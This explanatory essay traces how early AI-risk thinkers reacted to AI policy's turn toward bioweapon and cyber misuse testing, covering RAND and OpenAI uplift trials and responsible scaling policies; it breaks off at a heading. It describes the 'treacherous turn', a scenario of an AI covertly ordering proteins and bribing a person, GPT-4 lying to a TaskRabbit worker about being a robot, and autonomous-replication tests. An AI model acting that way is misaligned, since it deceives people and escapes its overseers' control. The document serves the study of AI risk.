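# How early AI-risk thinkers responded when AI policy turned to bioweapon and cyber misuse tests

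## The early AI-risk thinkers and where they placed misuse before 2023

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have based much of their AI safety policy on testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. If it could, the company must strengthen its safeguards. By 2023, a small group of writers had been warning for years, in one case since the early 2000s, that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Most of them feared a different danger, that people would build AI systems more capable than humans and be unable to control them.

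### Who they are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first of these thinkers, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Nate Soares joined MIRI in 2014, later ran it, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was among the first mainstream researchers to share the concern. Paul Christiano was writing about how to control advanced AI by the mid-2010s. He then ran OpenAI's team for aligning language models and left to found the Alignment Research Center. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark and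 others, held a conference in January 2015 that brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI risk.

The thinkers discussed here count as early because they argued before about 2017 that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. They formed their views before any language model was worth testing.

Holden Karnofsky belongs to the group too, but he came to it as a sceptic. He met MIRI's ideas in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. As he recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he found them fascinating and felt unqualified to judge them. He took the lack of support from computer scientists as a sign that strong counterarguments existed somewhere. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. His main technical objection was that its staff assumed future AI would be an "agent", which acts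 by itself to reach a goal, when it might as well be a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves the acting to a person. (A tool of that sort could not seize power. It would, however, serve whoever held it, which is where every worry about misuse begins.)

The reception of *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind. He had thought its message was much the same as MIRI's and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", Karnofsky found the critics' replies weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools and agents. The FLI conference persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. In 2016 he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

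### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. A terrorist who gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen is misusing it, and the chatbot is doing what its user wants.

Misalignment means that an AI system has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. In a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the stock example of people who want human flourishing but build a system that works towards a future with a great many paperclips.

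Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. In the same interview, Christiano describes a world that has handed nearly all its work to machines, including the work of its armies, as if every person had ten bad employees. By the time people notice that things are going badly, the machines control whatever people would need to take the work back.

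A misaligned system does not always lead to loss of control, because if it is weak its owners can switch it off and try again. Misuse does not require misalignment, since a perfectly obedient system is the most useful kind to a criminal. Early writers knew about both misuse and loss of control. Open Philanthropy's introduction to the subject warned that somebody might turn AI into a weapon or an instrument of social control, or might create an extremely powerful agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) later listed malicious use first among four categories, followed by AI races, organisational failures and "rogue AIs", an order that few of the early thinkers would have chosen before 2023.

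### Why control came first

Yudkowsky made his case at length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) starts from the remark that few people would deliberately choose to destroy the world. But plenty might push a button that would cause a global catastrophe if they felt sure that it did something else. He thought AI could be such a button, because optimistic researchers might assemble a working system without understanding it as a whole, believe on slight evidence that it would be friendly, and switch it on.

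Yudkowsky's example is an AI that learns to recognise smiling faces and treats human smiles as its reward. While the system is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work as intended. A far more capable version might satisfy the same measure by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Yudkowsky also expected AI to go from weak to strong suddenly, because an AI that can improve its own design might pass a threshold, as a nuclear reactor does. The process dies out if each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, but keeps growing if the average is 1.0006.

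Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, set out in 2000 to speed up the development of AI and turned to reducing its risks some years later. In 2010, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind.

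Bostrom kept the same order in *Superintelligence*. He described two problems for the sponsors of a powerful AI. The first is making sure that the human developers serve them, which he regarded as a matter for ordinary management. The second is making sure that the AI serves them. He thought this "control problem" needed new methods, and much of the book is about finding them. Its best-known warning is the "treacherous turn". A weak AI with bad goals has reason to behave well for as long as people can switch it off, so its good behaviour in that period is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong.

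Christiano imagined a slower failure. He told Filan that he thought "most often about alignment", and he put the expected loss from failing at it at 10 or 20 percent of humanity's potential. In his default picture, people hand more and more work to machines, without any war, until they resemble a very rich man whose instructions never quite lead to anything and who cannot find out why. When Filan asked about other dangers from AI, Christiano said that it might speed up history in general, which might bring a nuclear war sooner, and that society's thinking about what it wants might go astray once machines did most of the thinking. He did not mention terrorists using chatbots in that answer. Six months later, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that he thought AI systems deliberately disempowering humanity was "a much more likely failure mode" than humanity killing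 itself with destructive physical technologies.

They argued that very few people want to kill everyone, whereas an AI system could do it without hatred. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of an essay that Yudkowsky posted in June 2022, opens with the argument that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever system is not automatically kind; that researchers are not on course to learn how to give it the right goal; and that most goals give it reason to gather resources, improve itself and get people out of the way. In 2006, Yudkowsky conceded that an AI no cleverer than a human genius would be about as dangerous as a hostile human genius, which he considered a fairly mild risk, but he saw little reason to expect AI to stop there. Societies recover from most attacks and accidents and learn from them, but Yudkowsky holds that the first failure with a sufficiently capable AI would leave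 nobody alive to learn from it. He also thought that success with AI would help people deal with nearly every other dangerous technology, while success with those would do little to make AI safe.

These arguments were about machines that nobody had built, and no experiment at the time could have settled them. They depend heavily on how abruptly AI improves and what goals training produces. Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how abrupt the improvement would be, though he ranked the risks in the same order.

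The early AI-risk thinkers also wrote about misuse. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) has a chapter on it that covers autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, among other subjects, before the book turns to its main topic, the control problem. FLI published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015. Karnofsky thought misuse deserved some attention, but in a passage quoted in *Killer Robots and the Many Ways in Which AI Could Go Wrong*, he wrote that misuse scenarios should not "dominate our thinking" about AI any more than about other powerful technologies. These writers mostly discussed misuse by armies and governments, and rarely considered that an AI might coach an amateur through laboratory work in biology.

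### The biology in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's essay does involve biology, which has confused readers since. Critics often ask how a computer program could kill anybody, and Yudkowsky answers with a story in which an AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades a person, who doesn't know an AI is behind the request, to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds better machinery, which multiplies through the atmosphere, enters people's bloodstreams and kills everyone at the same moment. MIRI presents this as a lower bound, since a much more capable mind could do at least this well and would probably think of something better. The idea was already old by 2022. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft has a similar route through protein design and courier deliveries, which he guessed might take the AI about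 a week.

This story is easily confused with one about human misuse, as the economist Noah Smith shows in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026). He recalls arguing in 2023 that a language model could destroy humanity only by talking people into it or by teaching them how, for instance by instructing bioterrorists. He then quotes Yudkowsky's passage and calls the two scenarios "not too different". Smith now most fears a terrorist who strips the safeguards from an AI and has it design a hundred viruses.

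Smith is right that both stories need a model that can design dangerous biological agents, and that ability is a threat whether one fears terrorists or the model itself. But in Smith's story a terrorist who wants everyone dead uses the AI to kill them, while in Yudkowsky's the AI uses a person who only wants to be paid.

The right precautions depend on whether a person is misusing an AI or the AI is pursuing a plan of its own. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests hinders a terrorist, but it does nothing against a system with its own plan, because nobody has made a request. Screening DNA orders would hinder both, at least for a time, though Yudkowsky already thought in 2006 that a capable enough AI would find another path if people blocked one. The two dangers also arise at different levels of AI ability. A model that could guide a beginner through making a known pathogen would be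 a serious hazard in the wrong hands long before any model could invent self-replicating machinery.

### Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) was the main exception to the group's order of concerns. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept them from drawing a black one.

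His leading example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to release the same energy with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to suppress the discovery or confiscate the materials, but other scientists would soon repeat the work, and glass and metal are everywhere. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would start destroying cities.

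Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably watch and intercept everyone inside their borders, and there is no dependable way to solve problems between states. People's motives also vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

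Yudkowsky opened his chapter by observing that few people would deliberately destroy the world. Bostrom accepts this but takes little comfort from it, because what matters is how many people have the means. If N people are able to do it, and each independently has a probability p of wanting to, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p were one in a million, to pick a number for illustration, the chance would be about one in ten thousand with a hundred people able to act, 63 percent with a million, and over 99 percent with five million. Yudkowsky had also seen that danger grows as more people gain the means. He joked in the 2006 draft that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months, but he was thinking of someone who builds an AI that nobody can control.

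Bostrom argues that the more damage a technology does per use, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team needed a year to make a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. He notes that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda sought biological weapons. His main examples don't include AI systems, but his reasoning easily extends to them. An AI model that taught laboratory skills to beginners would increase the number of people able to cause such harm, even if it had no goals of its own.

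Bostrom describes a drastic general remedy that combines effective global governance with policing good enough to stop almost any individual. For weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make, such policing would require real-time surveillance of everyone. Against biological weapons in particular, he suggests partial measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored firms make DNA for everyone else. He calls the hypothesis an open question and thinks it unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

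## How bioweapon and cyber tests came to lead AI policy in 2023

Bostrom had argued that a destructive technology grows more dangerous as more people become able to use it. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar worry before the US Senate. He warned that language models might soon supply the expertise whose lack stops most people from carrying out a biological attack. Within four months the American and British governments had announced institutes to test for such dangers. No one had yet published a controlled trial of whether a model helped with a biological attack.

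### Amodei and Russell before the Senate

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses on 25 July: Amodei, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks by when he expected them. He said bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. In two to three years, AI might be good enough at science and engineering that people could use it to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. The longer-term risk was from systems so autonomous that people might struggle to control them, and that might at the extreme threaten humanity as a whole.

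Amodei asked the senators to focus on risks two to three years away. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI systems could supply the specialised knowledge that an attacker would need and could not find in textbooks or on Google. AI systems at the time filled in some of the missing steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that future systems would fill in all of them unless companies added safeguards. He gave only an outline of the findings and offered the senators a private briefing.

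Amodei thought loss of control was too abstract and distant for lawmakers to address directly, and suggested approaching it through more imminent risks that "serve as practice". He proposed requiring new models to pass a battery of safety tests during development and before release. Misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity would have top priority, because it was imminent and severe. The tests could also measure whether a system could escape control, and he named Christiano's Alignment Research Center as a group already working on such tests. He proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the process. He also told the senators that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

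Russell, by contrast, began with the problem of controlling AI. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he describes a decade of work on how people can keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. With language models, he told the senators, "we don't even know what their objectives are", since they learn by imitating people and probably absorb human goals in the process. He raises human extinction in the opening summary of his written testimony, later published in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023). He discusses biosecurity much further down, among new risks that he thought were appearing almost weekly. He cited a drug-discovery program that its makers had used to propose toxic compounds, and an experiment in which MIT students questioned chatbots about pandemics.

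Russell wanted regulators to recall any system that broke the rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build biological weapons. He also wanted a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. He said it was no excuse for developers to claim they could not prevent these things.

Both men supported outside testing, but they expected different things from it. Under Amodei's scheme, a model that passed could be sold. Russell thought analysis should show a safe AI system to be as predictable as an aircraft's autopilot, and no amount of testing can give that assurance about a machine whose workings nobody understands. In December, he drew on the same testimony in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios".

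### How a misuse evaluation works

The simplest misuse evaluation is a set of questions with an answer key. Developers can run one cheaply on every new model, but it measures the model's knowledge, which may differ a good deal from what a person could do with the model's help. Transformer's 2026 overview, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, reports that leading models had near-perfect scores on common biology quizzes as early as 2023. That textbook knowledge does not teach a beginner to measure a tiny volume of liquid cleanly or work out why an experiment failed.

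In red teaming, experts pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. They often succeed, but their success is hard to interpret if a search engine would have given them the same answer.

An uplift trial deals with that problem by adding a comparison group. Researchers give all the volunteers the same tasks and internet access, but give the AI model only to a randomly chosen group. Judges score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the average score with the model minus the average score without it. Such trials are slow and expensive, and in biology each one exposes another group of people to sensitive information.

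Cyber tests are easier to run than biological ones. An evaluator can hide a piece of text on a practice network and see whether the model retrieves it, without volunteers or judges. The biological equivalent would be growing something dangerous, so evaluators have to use written plans, quiz answers or harmless laboratory tasks as substitutes.

Public models refuse many suspicious requests, so testing one measures its safeguards as well as its ability. That works for assessing misuse by ordinary customers, but to assess what someone could do after stealing the model or removing its safeguards, evaluators need a version that answers every request.

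### Two early trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published for the think tank RAND, was one of the first trials with a comparison group. Twelve main teams of three researchers had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per researcher, to write a plan for a fictional attacker. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023.

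Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan fails if either its biology or its operations fail, so Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. Its combined score was 2.37, below the ordinary average of 2.88, because this method gives more weight to the lower score.

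The four internet-only teams scored 3.21, 4.32, 3.57 and 2.99, an average of 3.52. The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, slightly worse, for an uplift of 3.30 − 3.52 = −0.22. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time.

This is weak evidence of anything. Given how widely the scores varied, a 95 percent confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. One of the two models also refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than what software it had. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or of language models came last and third from last, although they had a model. The best score of all went to a late-starting team of people skilled at getting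 round safeguards, but its chat logs suggested that it owed its success in biology to diligent reading of scientific papers. (That team's plan also skipped the final round of judging, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.)

No plan was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, but noted that they had not measured how far beyond. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) thought RAND had overstated even this limited finding by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the trial tested only whether people could write a plan.

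Six days after RAND's study, OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half had GPT-4 as well. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, which blinded graders marked out of 10. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse requests. The students used the ordinary version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get past its refusals.

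GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant by the researchers' standard. They required stronger evidence for each comparison because they had made many, and twenty comparisons will on average produce one "significant" result by luck. If they had tested only total accuracy, without this correction, the difference would have been significant. OpenAI itself questioned the usual standard, which is meant to limit false alarms, since people testing for a catastrophe should worry more about missing a real danger.

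OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift". The company had no established way to decide how much uplift should cause alarm, so it chose a score of 8 out of 10 as its threshold for concern and counted how many people reached it. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. The researchers were also surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. Because bioterrorism is rare despite this, they suspected that the real obstacles were laboratory access and practical expertise, which their trial did not test.

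A difference of a few points on a marking scale is hard to convert into a risk of attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to make a biological weapon. Assuming, for illustration, a one-in-a-million chance that each of them would want to, the formula from Bostrom's argument gives about a 3 percent chance of at least one attempt. If AI made the number of capable people ten times larger, the chance would rise to 26 percent. Neither trial measured whether GPT-4 or its rivals would increase the number of people able to make such a weapon.

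### From the executive order to the NIST draft

Before these results came out, on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, as Mouton and colleagues summarise it, required companies to test whether people could use their most advanced systems to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report what they found to the government. The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden also told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from firms that screen their orders. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the DNA rule took effect.

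The order also mentioned loss of control. It defined the models it covered by giving three examples of dangerous abilities: making CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to build or use, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Two days later the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Beforehand it had asked leading AI companies to publish their policies in nine areas:

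- responsible capability scaling, meaning stronger safeguards as models become more capable
- evaluations and red teaming
- reporting and sharing information about models
- security, including protection of the trained models against theft
- ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controls on training data

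The first request closely resembled the responsible scaling policy Anthropic had published in September. Soares of MIRI replied that the list as a whole was worth having but far from enough. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. In it, they named both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control as sources of substantial risk, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

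Both governments used the occasion to announce permanent testing bodies. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, set up earlier that year, into the AI Safety Institute, which planned to test models for dangerous knowledge and cyber skills, as well as for deception and the ability to copy themselves. The United States put its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the agency that Amodei had recommended in July.

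NIST published the American institute's first draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), on 26 July 2024, the deadline set by Biden's order. It advised developers to work out who might misuse a planned model and how, decide how much risk they would accept, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and delay release until they had dealt with it. The draft covered only deliberate misuse, which left out systems that evaded human control on their own. MIRI was among those who wrote to NIST about the draft.

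### Why misuse led

Officials were already familiar with the threat of biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo had tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, and anthrax letters had killed five Americans in 2001. Peppin and colleagues trace the worry about language models to an older idea in biosecurity, that access to knowledge makes an attack more likely. Officials could accept that idea without any view on whether machines might one day have their own goals. Amodei conceded that the long-term risks, by contrast, "might sound like science fiction".

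Misuse also fell within the work of existing institutions, whereas no agency had ever been responsible for stopping a machine from taking power. Governments had intelligence services, weapons laboratories and cyber defence agencies, whose staff were cleared to handle secrets and could judge whether an alarming answer was actually dangerous. By the summer of 2024, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos was assessing how GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks in biological research (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*).

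Misuse was also easier to test for. Evaluators could check whether a model answered virology questions correctly or broke into a practice network. It is much harder to write a test for whether a system would turn on its developers. If Bostrom was right that such a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, which he called the "treacherous turn", a reassuring result might mean nothing. Misuse tests avoid this problem if the model is merely a tool, because a tool has no motive to hide what it can do.

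The ability to measure a danger is a reason to start with it, but does not make it more likely. In one database, which listed 209,706 terrorist attacks over the previous fifty years, RAND's researchers found only 36 biological attacks, with a median death toll of zero. People who put biology first relied on the size of the worst case and on a forecast about future models, much as the early AI-risk thinkers did when they put loss of control first. The forecast about biology, however, would be tested within two or three years.

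### The charge of propaganda

Some critics thought the evidence on biology was a pretext. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) made this case in *Propaganda or Science*, posted on the forum LessWrong that November. 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify.

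The blogger would take such evidence seriously only if it showed that language models give people information they could not easily get elsewhere, and that lack of this information is what stops them from making weapons. Anyone can read how an atomic bomb works, but few can obtain enriched uranium. If knowledge were only 0.1 percent of the difficulty, a model that supplied all of it would hardly matter.

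Almost nothing met that standard. Some citations led to statements by Anthropic, and nobody outside the company could inspect its data. Most of the rest depended on the MIT experiment that Russell had mentioned to the Senate. Three small groups of students without scientific training had questioned chatbots for an hour, and the experimenters concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. Neither that experiment nor a newer one by people at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio included a group using only a search engine.

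1a3orn then looked at who had funded the research. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's grant-maker, had given at least $5 million to the centre that published the policy paper and about $1.4 million to SecureBio. 1a3orn wrote that the funder might have been sincerely curious and unlucky in its researchers, or might have wanted citations to support a ban on open models that it already favoured. 1a3orn suspected something in between, and complained that none of this research could have found that open models were safe.

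The press was asking similar questions. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was helping pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December it reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order. To critics, a network of people worried about human extinction seemed to be using fears of bioweapons to win restrictions they wanted for other reasons.

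In the replies under 1a3orn's post, a co-author of the newer experiment agreed that a search-engine group would have made it more rigorous, and that it did not show that current models increased the risk. But the co-author argued that future models would act as cheap expert tutors, and asked whether sceptics would also bet that AI would do nothing for drug research over the next three to ten years. Other commenters pointed out that the policy paper was about future models, and that one of its footnotes said explicitly that it was not calling existing ones too risky. 1a3orn accepted that the post should have paid more attention to this, but noted that the paper also called it prudent to assume that the next generation might be dangerous.

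A SecureBio employee argued that people who study biological threats learn things that would be irresponsible to publish, so their public evidence will always look weaker than their reasons. 1a3orn answered that if an organisation wants laws passed on the strength of secret information, everything it does publish must be above reproach, and it should pay trusted opponents to check its work. Outsiders have no way to judge secret evidence, including Amodei's in July.

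An employee of another Open Philanthropy grantee wrote that the funder had almost never asked that organisation for particular work. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, and 1a3orn cited a researcher there for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a bioweapon. The better rebuttal came two months later, when RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded, published a trial that found no uplift from current LLMs. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* publicised the trial on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who share the funder's concerns. The person who posted it did so partly because they had passed on earlier claims of danger and wanted the negative result to be heard too.

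1a3orn was largely right about the evidence of 2023, and RAND and OpenAI ran the kind of comparison the post had found missing. The suspicion about motives is harder to support. Amodei had told the Senate openly that work on nearer dangers would be practice for the distant ones, and RAND's null result would have been of little use to a funder that wanted only alarming results. A null result on the models of 2023 also did not refute a forecast about later ones, as Mouton himself cautioned in remarks reported by DailyAI. Experts were still divided in 2025. Peppin and colleagues judged that the published evidence did not support the popular fears, while Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, concluded that models could already guide a motivated user.

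## Christiano and Karnofsky: capability tests as a first step toward binding rules, 2023–2024

A test for a dangerous ability achieves little unless someone has decided what to do about the result. OpenAI had to choose its own threshold for concern in its biology trial, and nothing obliged the company to act if GPT-4 crossed it. In 2023 Christiano and Karnofsky helped develop a plan in which companies would promise in advance to hold back any model with certain abilities until their safeguards were strong enough, and governments would later make such promises compulsory. The idea grew out of tests on GPT-4 that had little to do with terrorists or criminals.

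### ARC Evals and GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to ARC Evals, a small team that Beth Barnes led at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The team became a separate organisation, METR, later that year. ARC Evals wanted to know whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without its developers by getting money, renting computers and installing copies of itself on them. A model with this ability, which researchers call autonomous replication, would be hard to shut down because people would have to track down every copy.

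The team connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run commands on a computer, reason in writing about its next step and pass jobs to copies of itself. They tested it on parts of the larger task, such as setting up a language model on a new server, sending a deceptive message to a particular person, hiding traces of its activity and hiring people online. OpenAI reported in the system card, the safety document it published with the model, that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself.

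In an episode that became famous, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had poor eyesight. GPT-4 could evidently deceive someone during a task, but the researchers were not testing whether it would try to escape if left alone.

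GPT-4's failure to copy itself was somewhat reassuring. If a model cannot copy itself even when people encourage it to, its goals matter much less for the time being. But ARC Evals could not train GPT-4 further on the tasks, as a determined user might, and never had the final version, which was better at some of them. Testing for ability let Christiano's group say something about loss of control without first solving the problem of the "treacherous turn".

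### From tests to responsible scaling policies

Over the following months, ARC Evals worked out what companies should do with such results, and Karnofsky helped define the idea and argue for it publicly. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that an RSP states the level of AI capability a company can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when continuing would be too dangerous until those safeguards improve. "Scaling" means making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power.

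METR describes RSPs as a first step that companies could take by themselves and expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The group's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, has a warmer introduction that calls RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" and says the group wants to help companies prevent dangerous situations without undue burdens. Some readers who disliked RSPs said they would have been less critical if ARC Evals and Anthropic had stated the need for regulation more loudly.

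Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and placed its own models at ASL-2. A model could reach ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Among misuse risks, Anthropic began with bioweapons. A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs of autonomous replication in a test that Anthropic developed with Christiano and ARC Evals.

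The replication test was deliberately easy to pass. A model had to pass half of a list of tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in just 10 percent of attempts. Barnes's team also wanted testers to spend about $1,000 of computing on each task and to train the model on similar tasks, so that a poor result would reflect the model's inability rather than too little effort by the testers.

Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods. It aimed to set its test thresholds a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous. A model that just missed the threshold in one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the dangerous level. This assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power. If they jump, as Yudkowsky had long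 expected, a model could go from below the threshold to the dangerous level between two tests.

Before deploying an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to show that world-class experts could not get seriously dangerous help from it. Before training one, the company would need security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model and even states would find stealing it expensive. Anthropic would also have to define ASL-4. If it could not meet the requirements in time, it would pause.

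### Christiano's case for RSPs

In late October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Christiano published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He was not neutral, since he had helped refine the idea of such policies and was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. But his position went well beyond anything Anthropic had promised.

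Christiano thought AI companies did not understand the science well enough to deploy superhuman AI without considerable risk, and that their security was too weak even to train it safely. If safeguards did not improve, he wrote, a pause would eventually be necessary. He thought pausing immediately would be the safest course in an ideal world. But he considered it defensible for a company to continue while the risk was low, if it had a good plan for noticing and responding to a higher risk.

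An RSP would put that plan in writing, so outsiders could check it, complain about its gaps and demand better, which they cannot do with a vague promise to be careful. It would also press a company to finish its safeguards, since the company would otherwise have to stop. Christiano still wanted regulation, because some companies would never adopt an RSP, nobody would properly oversee those that did, and the public ought to demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He thought the risk was large enough that a competent state would regulate at once, perhaps by requiring better security before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones.

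He wrote that a global, lasting and enforced pause, including limits on making some computer hardware, would reduce the risk further. But he thought it unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and did not want it to be the only option. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because chip factories would keep working, so developers could catch up quickly once the pause ended, and the work might move to countries with laxer rules.

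Christiano's support for RSPs depended on his expectation that they would give governments tested procedures to copy and make serious precautions seem normal. He said he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they made regulation harder. Most of the people he had talked to who knew more about policy agreed with him, but he admitted that he was no expert.

Christiano liked Anthropic's policy mainly for its concrete threshold. He put the chance that the threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent. But he called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and wanted outside audits of Anthropic's security. He would also have preferred independent oversight, since Anthropic's board could change the policy by itself.

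### The argument over a tenfold reduction

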